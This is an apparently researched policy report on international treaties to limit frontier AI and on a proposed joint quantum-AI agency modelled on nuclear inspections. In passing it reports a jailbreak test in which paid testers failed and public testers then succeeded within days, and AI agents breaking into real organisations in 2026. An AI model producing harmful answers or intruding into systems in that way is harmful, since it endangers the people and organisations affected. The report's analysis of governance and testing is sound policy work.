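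Baker and colleagues want to use technology to protect secrets. A secure computer could examine a model and report only whether it complied with the rules. Inspectors would then learn much less, but both governments would first have to trust the computer, and current AI chips may not be secure enough against a skilled intelligence service. Baker and colleagues also warn that any device that can switch off another country's chips could be abused, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use.

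### Treaties that allow development to continue

A conditional treaty would pause development only of models that testers judged too dangerous. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes that AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, agree on a compute threshold and revise it as methods improve. The institutes would examine each model above the threshold during development and check the company's security and management. If they found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to ensure that development paused. The rules would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and both the United States and China would need to join the treaty.

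This would let safe models go ahead and avoid a general ban on research. But much would depend on the tests, and Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues report a proposal by the researcher Luca Righetti to look for evidence that would convince a sceptical official, such as a randomised trial of whether AI helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Hong and colleagues have since run a trial on related laboratory tasks, but its result was inconclusive. Such a result would let development continue if governments had to prove a danger before pausing a model, but not if companies had to prove safety.

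The threshold is just as unsettled. Earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would begin regulation at levels from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. China had no single official safety institute in early 2025, though five Chinese organisations together did similar work. The institutes would have to accept one another's results, since a government is unlikely to let foreign testers examine its most sensitive models.

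ICT4Peace (2026) proposes binding rules only for loss of control and for biological, cyber and military misuse, and only for systems above a threshold of compute and ability. Everything else could remain voluntary or national. Governments made a similar division after the 2008 financial crisis, when they agreed on common standards only for banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system.

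The Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks is also meant to be narrow. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) describes its five parts. Governments would ban certain uses, such as systems that enable weapons of mass destruction, and agree on common standards for managing extreme risks. They would exchange reports of accidents and near misses, and set up an international insurance scheme. Under a "two-key" rule, both the developer and an independent body would have to approve the most dangerous scientific models before release.

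The two-key rule would do the most to prevent misuse, because it applies before anyone can download the model. It would work only if the independent body could see the model and had the legal power to refuse. Insurance seems better suited to smaller accidents, because no insurer could pay for millions of deaths. Insurers could still insist on good safety practices before covering a developer. The compute threshold that Sundeep Waslekar suggested for insurance is 100 to 1,000 times the level at which the draft treaty's ban begins, so most companies would be unaffected.

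The compact gives an unusually large role to countries that buy AI. Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026) argues that countries such as Brazil and South Africa could require safety certificates for systems that their governments and banks use. ICT4Peace reports that speakers at the compact's launch in July 2026 also suggested using a country's minerals as a bargaining tool. Certificate requirements rely on the same market power as the Brussels effect, and importing countries could adopt them without waiting for the United States or China. They would not affect criminals, who can run downloaded models without a certificate.

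There are some signs that the two largest powers could accept a narrow agreement. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists, according to GCSP. But the AI measures they announced in September did not include one. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026, and with less than a month left they have not done so.

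### When the limits would end

The draft treaty has no end date. Governments might lift the limits once researchers had reliably solved alignment problems for years, experts agreed that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence, and there were strong controls against misuse. Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions open. Since the Council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the limits in place for everyone indefinitely.

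Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes a five-year limit on compute. Meanwhile, a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If members could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A country that wanted to resume development could therefore refuse to agree. If governments disagreed, Finke's plan would probably end the limits, whereas the draft treaty would keep them.

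It is hard to find a condition for ending the limits that both reflects the real danger and is easy to check. A fixed date is easy to check but gives no information about safety. Counting AI incidents is only slightly better, since even if models do no harm under the limits, a dangerous one might follow when the limits end. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause incidents on purpose.

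Progress in safety research would be a more accurate guide, but even a clear test of it can mislead. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the test opened to the public, several people did so within five days. If governments had made the first result their condition for lifting the limits, they would have lifted them too soon.

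Ending a treaty could also be dangerous. Finke assumes a treaty would limit compute but not ban research, so training methods would keep improving. If they became three times as efficient each year, they would be 243 times as efficient after five years. If the treaty then ended, a company could combine these methods with all the chips it already had and make several years of progress at once. Finke envisages raising the limit in steps, which would reduce this danger as long as members accepted each step.

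The two plans also differ on early withdrawal. Finke would require four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to build a large data centre, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. The draft requires 12 months, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. This would protect the other members much better, but a government that expected to change its mind might refuse to join.

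### Objections to a halt

The draft's greatest political weakness is probably the power it gives its enforcers. Officials would know where almost every AI chip was and what leading researchers were working on, and a government could use that information against its critics. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers and openness as safeguards. They also argue that the present course is worse, since a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in command of it. That comparison is fair if such a system is close, but it does not justify letting the United States and China judge their own use of force. A stronger draft would give other members a vote on that.

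A halt would also sacrifice some benefits. People could still use existing models, and the exceptions might allow new ones for medicine. But software makers would not have newer general-purpose models to help them find security flaws, and a medical discovery delayed by ten years would come too late for some patients it might have cured. Scher and colleagues acknowledge these losses and the damage to financial markets, but consider them smaller than the risk of extinction.

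No check could rule out cheating, but a secret project would need chips, electricity and many people who stayed silent. Each additional layer of verification raises the chance of detecting the project through one of these. The draft treaty is weaker against a small group that discovers how to train AI with far less computing power, because the group would leave few such signs.

Developers are also learning to train one model across several distant sites, which makes monitoring only the largest sites less useful. The draft therefore treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster, wherever they are. It also restricts research into such training methods, though nobody can withdraw those already published. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. That would make the treaty more expensive and intrusive.

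Many people doubt that superintelligence is near or that it would be so dangerous. In a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, most put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, below 10% if AI came to outperform people at every task, but 38% put it at 10% or higher. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance would be unacceptable in any other industry.

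That is a strong reason to act, but the treaty has dangers of its own. Suppose it would halve the risk from AI but add a 1% chance of an equally terrible war over enforcement. If the original risk was 10%, the treaty would be worth having, because it would remove five percentage points of risk and add one. If the original risk was 1%, it would remove only half a point and do more harm than good. People who agree about the technology may therefore still disagree about the treaty if they differ on how likely it is that someone would have to use force to uphold it.

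Governments can begin before they settle this. Scher and colleagues outline a gradual approach that starts with a joint declaration, shared information and research on verification, then moves on to secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel that the United States and China are planning would fit into these early stages. Better verification methods would also be useful for a conditional treaty, and governments could develop them without first agreeing to stop anything.

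## The proposal for one agency for quantum technology and AI

The draft treaty on superintelligence deals only with AI. The technology lawyer Mauritz Kop wants one agency to oversee both AI and quantum technology, under a UN treaty similar to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nuclear inspections work largely because bomb material is scarce and inspectors can weigh it. This is partly true of AI chips and quantum computers, but not of the models and algorithms that run on them. So far governments have agreed only on non-binding texts about quantum technology, and in 2026 Kop argued that the G7's next steps did not need a treaty.

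### What the agency would do

Kop, who founded Stanford University's Center for Responsible Quantum Technology, proposed a quantum non-proliferation treaty in *Towards an Atomic Agency for Quantum-AI* (Kop, 2025). The treaty would control the spread of certain high-risk quantum technologies, guarantee members the right to peaceful research, and commit them to future limits on some quantum-enabled weapons. An agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear plants, would monitor whether members complied.

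Members would declare their activities to the agency, whose staff would study the declarations, monitor sites remotely and visit them "where agreed". Kop expects them to sometimes need intrusive access to research laboratories and data centres. The staff would report their findings to the members and to bodies such as the UN, but the outline gives them no power to punish anyone. The United States and China could each veto Security Council action against themselves.

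The treaty would bind the states that joined it, with different duties for those that do advanced research. It would apply to companies only through national law. In return, members would get access to less sensitive quantum technology, joint research, a say in technical standards and assurances against threats such as having their secrets decrypted. Those assurances are probably the most attractive offer, but a government would find them hard to rely on because it cannot see whether someone else is reading its messages. Kop suggests bringing in China by offering it a real role in writing the rules and reducing trade barriers, including export controls. Washington has so far kept export controls out of its AI talks with Beijing.

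AI's place in the plan is much less clear. Kop mentions AI applications related to quantum technology, systems that combine the two, and autonomous weapons. But the treaty outline has no compute threshold, no safety tests for models and no rule on open-weight releases. An agency that covered only combined systems would have no frontier models to inspect. To cover those models, governments would have to add rules like those in the draft treaty on superintelligence.

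### How nuclear inspections work

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, sets the rules, and the IAEA checks whether states follow them. The treaty lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons, though they promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire such weapons and must let the IAEA check their nuclear material. If a state breaks its inspection agreement, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council.

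The inspectors work mainly by keeping accounts of nuclear material. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that a uranium bomb normally needs. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched uranium, as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. Even a perfect process would need about 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium to produce that much, and real processes need more. Enrichment also requires a specialized plant, which few countries have.

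If a plant starts the year with 400 kilograms of enriched uranium, receives 100 and ships 150, it should have 350 left. If inspectors measure only 340, the operator has to explain the missing 10. This method works because removing uranium from a store always leaves less of it there. Seals and cameras make it harder to move material between visits, and dust samples can reveal undeclared enrichment.

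Nuclear non-proliferation has also had failures. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites, and inspectors learned the full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. Governments then agreed on stronger inspections, but states can choose whether to accept them. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Still, nine states have nuclear weapons today, whereas in 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them during the 1970s. The treaty helped limit the number, but so did alliances and the cost of a bomb.

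### What inspectors could count

Kop notes that algorithms, software and data are intangible, which makes it much harder to define what a treaty should control. His proposal would therefore work much better for some parts of AI and quantum technology than for others:

| | Scarcity | Detection | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | Scarce, and few countries can make it | Inspectors can weigh it and find traces in dust | Impossible |
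| AI chips | Millions exist, but few factories make the best ones | Large clusters are easy to find, small ones hard | Very difficult |
| Model weights | Not scarce once someone publishes them | Almost impossible on a private computer | Takes minutes or hours |
| Quantum processors | Powerful ones are rare | Sales of special parts leave records, but a machine can fit in a room | Difficult |
| Quantum algorithms | Not scarce once someone publishes them | Nothing physical to find | As easy as copying a paper |

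AI chips are the closest match to uranium because inspectors could count them. But counting the chips does not show what they are doing, so inspectors would also need the methods RAND and others have described.

Bookkeeping does not work for model weights, because a thief can copy them without removing the original, and a count would show nothing missing. An agency would have to check how well a company guards the weights and examine the model before release.

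Quantum processors are somewhere in between. The no-cloning theorem, which the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto mentions, means that nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. It does not protect the machine's design or its programs, which are ordinary information. A spy who stole both could give them to another laboratory, but that laboratory would still have to build the hardware.

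An agency would do better to track finished quantum equipment, such as the special refrigerators that export controls already cover, than the supply of parts and materials. The OECD's *Mapping the global quantum ecosystem* (2025) warns that the supply of some important inputs, including industrial diamonds and aluminium oxide, is increasingly concentrated. But diamonds are also used in cutting tools and aluminium oxide in sandpaper, so tracking every shipment would produce many false alarms.

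It would also be hard to decide which machines to inspect. If the treaty set its limit at a million qubits, based on Gidney's estimate for breaking RSA, and better methods then reduced the number of qubits needed by another factor of 20, the limit would have to fall to 50,000. A better bomb design can reduce the amount of uranium needed, but by a much smaller factor.

A quantum computer that could break RSA might also help chemists design medicines. Inspectors could read the programs its owner declared, but the owner could run a different one after they left. Misuse might also leave no trace. A government could decrypt stolen messages for years without its victims noticing, whereas instruments around the world can pick up the shock of a nuclear test.

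Kop acknowledges most of these difficulties and expects governments to resist inspections that expose state or trade secrets. He suggests concentrating on a few high-risk abilities, using more automated monitoring than the nuclear inspectors had at first, and reviewing the rules more often. The treaty could also begin with voluntary codes. These changes are sensible, but a voluntary code would lack the compulsory inspections that make the nuclear model worth copying.

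### The non-binding texts on quantum technology

Governments have not come close to negotiating such a treaty. In June 2025, weeks after Kop published the plan, G7 leaders met in Kananaskis, Canada, and issued the *Kananaskis Common Vision for the Future of Quantum Technologies* (G7, 2025). They promised to support research and investment, protect supply chains, prevent leaks of sensitive technology and promote new encryption in good time, and they set up a joint working group. But they wrote that "a global regulatory framework is not yet appropriate" at such an early stage.

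The text contained 21 commitments, the first that any G7 summit had made on quantum technology, according to the G7 Research Group. At the next summit, in Évian, France, in June 2026, leaders made 172 commitments in nine documents, but few concerned quantum computing, according to *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance* (Kirton, 2026). They devoted one sentence of the *Leaders' statement for a more balanced, durable and resilient growth* (G7, 2026) to the subject, saying that they intended to keep preparing the financial system for quantum technology and remained committed to securing supply chains.

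Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2026 Evian Summit Goals Set and Met*, published an A− grade for the goal of adopting post-quantum cryptography safely, based on that sentence. The grade seems generous, since the sentence refers to a report by a group of G7 central banks but does not mention encryption. The Banque de France's *About the G7 Quantum Technologies Working Group* describes the group's approach as "non-prescriptive", so banks should not expect orders from the group.

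Lower-level officials have produced more practical advice. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2026), reports that the G7's cybersecurity working group adopted recommendations to help organisations prepare for new encryption, and that these recommendations do not replace national rules.

On 28 May 2026, the OECD adopted its Recommendation on Quantum Technologies. Kop describes it as the first standard agreed between governments for developing and using these technologies responsibly. It covers democratic values, secure access to technology, collaboration and accountability. Ministers welcomed it at the OECD's annual meeting (OECD, 2026), but OECD recommendations are not legally binding, and neither China nor Russia is a member. Business at OECD, which represents companies, also welcomed it, but warned that differing export controls and limits on research could create unintended barriers.

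The discussion closest to Kop's plan took place in March 2024 at the UN institute UNIDIR, where an expert roundtable considered what quantum governance could learn from the IAEA and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Kop reports that the discussion highlighted the value of a dedicated international body to monitor quantum technology, verify compliance and help states build expertise. Only governments could negotiate a treaty to create such a body.

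Most other cooperation takes place among allies. The Quantum Development Group has 13 members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea, but not China. At a meeting in London in spring 2026, the members agreed to work together on research security, investment and technical standards, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. Such a group can agree fairly quickly because its members already trust one another, but it does nothing to restrain China, their main rival.

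### Kop's case for acting without a treaty

Just before the Évian summit, Kop set out a more modest plan in *Why Quantum Governance Needs More Than a Common Vision at Évian* (2026). Kop thought the Kananaskis text named the right concerns but lacked timelines, benchmarks and a way to hold members to their promises. Kop argued that another statement of shared values "would cost little and change less".

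Kop wanted the G7 to take five decisions. Its members would set common dates for replacing encryption in critical infrastructure and report on their progress every year. They would identify the weakest points in quantum supply chains, take a common position on technical standards, and coordinate export controls that protect security while restricting trade and research as little as possible. They would also examine whether a few companies and states were gaining too much control over the technology. The working group would turn these decisions into five products, each with a deadline and a responsible institution, and report to the leaders in 2027.

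"These decisions do not require a treaty," Kop wrote. Kop cited the G7's coordination of sanctions within months as evidence that it can act quickly. The sentence on quantum technology that the leaders agreed on at Évian set no deadlines.

This is only a partial change of mind. Kop's 2025 essay also suggested starting with existing organisations and a non-binding UN declaration, because a new treaty would be hard to negotiate. But the two plans deal with different problems. New encryption protects a country's future messages from anyone who builds a code-breaking machine. The treaty would try to control who builds one and how they use it, so it would need China's participation.

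A G7 deadline for new encryption is also much easier to uphold than a treaty. A country that misses the deadline leaves its own secrets exposed, so it gains little by cheating, whereas a country that broke a treaty by secretly keeping a code-breaking machine could read everyone else's messages. The G7 plan is therefore much more likely to reduce the danger soon.

The plans could also conflict. In 2025 Kop argued that China should help design the rules instead of just receiving them. In 2026 Kop wanted the G7 to agree on standards so that "less-aligned coalitions" would not set them. If the G7 had already settled the important standards, Beijing would have less reason to join a treaty that offered it a say in them. A common G7 position could still serve as an opening offer if the G7 members were willing to change it.

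### The case for one framework

AI may help scientists develop quantum computers, and quantum computers may one day help to train AI. The OECD's AI blog covers this growing link in a series that begins with *How quantum technologies could open new frontiers for AI*. *NATO unveils quantum roadmap reshaping defence with AI, space breakthroughs* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that at a meeting in Washington in September 2026, a NATO-supported group of experts discussed what "AI–quantum convergence" means for defence.

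The best argument for a common framework comes from encryption. The AI models found an attack on lattices and weaknesses in encryption now in use without a quantum computer. An agency that inspected only quantum laboratories would have missed both discoveries, and one that tested models only for biological dangers might have missed them too. Governments need a single place to report a serious flaw in encryption, whether a person, an AI model or a quantum computer found it. That office would need good cryptographers and secure communications, but not inspectors.

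If quantum computers could someday train AI models well, that would be another reason for one agency to cover both technologies. A developer could do part of the training on a quantum computer and add little to the official count of floating-point operations. Experts in both technologies would have to work out a fair way to convert quantum operations into floating-point operations. At present this is only a possibility, and an AI treaty could deal with it without a joint agency by letting its members change how they measure compute.

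Shared supply chains are a weaker argument for a single agency. Both technologies need precise manufacturing equipment, and the same national offices often handle export licences for both. But an inspector who counts AI chips in Taiwan learns nothing about a shipment of lasers for a quantum computer. It would make sense to share customs data, but combining the inspectors into one team would save little.

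Quantum technology and AI share some expertise. Computer science jobs make up 26% of the quantum vacancies in the OECD report, and jobs in science and research another 25%. A joint agency could use the same lawyers, computer security staff and some of the same programmers for both fields. But someone who measures the error rates of qubits would not normally know how to test whether an AI model can help make a virus.

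A joint negotiation would give governments more to trade. Kop writes that China leads in quantum communication, while the United States has an edge in quantum computing hardware and algorithms. If AI chips were included, each country would have something the other might want. But a larger package also gives governments more to block. Russia's veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement shows how easily a wider conflict can stop a technical agreement. If warnings about encryption were part of a treaty on AI chips, a dispute over chips could hold up the warnings.

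### The case for separate agreements

Breaking encryption and making a biological weapon are different dangers. New encryption can protect against the first without a treaty, but there is no similar remedy for the second. A quantum computer would not help the four people planning a biological weapon in the earlier example, so an agency that controlled quantum hardware would not stop them, but compulsory tests of AI models before release might.

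The timescales differ too. AI agents broke into real organisations in the summer of 2026, while no quantum computer can yet break the encryption that protects those organisations. If governments had to define dangerous quantum technology first, an agreement on AI might be delayed by years. A treaty written now might also restrict quantum research that turns out to be harmless, which is one of Kop's own concerns.

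Nuclear history offers some support for separate agreements. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* points out that governments created the IAEA, the NPT and the American–Soviet arms reduction treaty START separately, in 1956, 1970 and 1991. The IAEA had therefore been working for more than a decade when the NPT took effect. Governments could likewise set up a small technical body for AI now and give it more rules to enforce as they agree on them.

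The EU is also handling quantum technology and AI separately, through a proposed Quantum Act and the AI Act. The Quantum Act would support research, secure supply chains and coordinate the move to new encryption. The European Parliament and the member states still have to approve it, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes Quantum Act to boost quantum technology industry* (2026).

The nuclear model is worth adapting for large AI training runs, but an AI agency would gain little from also inspecting quantum laboratories. A joint warning system for encryption makes sense now, alongside the work already under way to replace vulnerable encryption. If quantum sensors ever made submarines easier to find, the nuclear-armed states would be the right ones to discuss it, since they would have to decide how to keep a crisis from escalating. Kop's combined agency would become more useful if developers began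 training powerful AI models on quantum computers. An AI treaty could let its members extend inspections to those machines if that happened.
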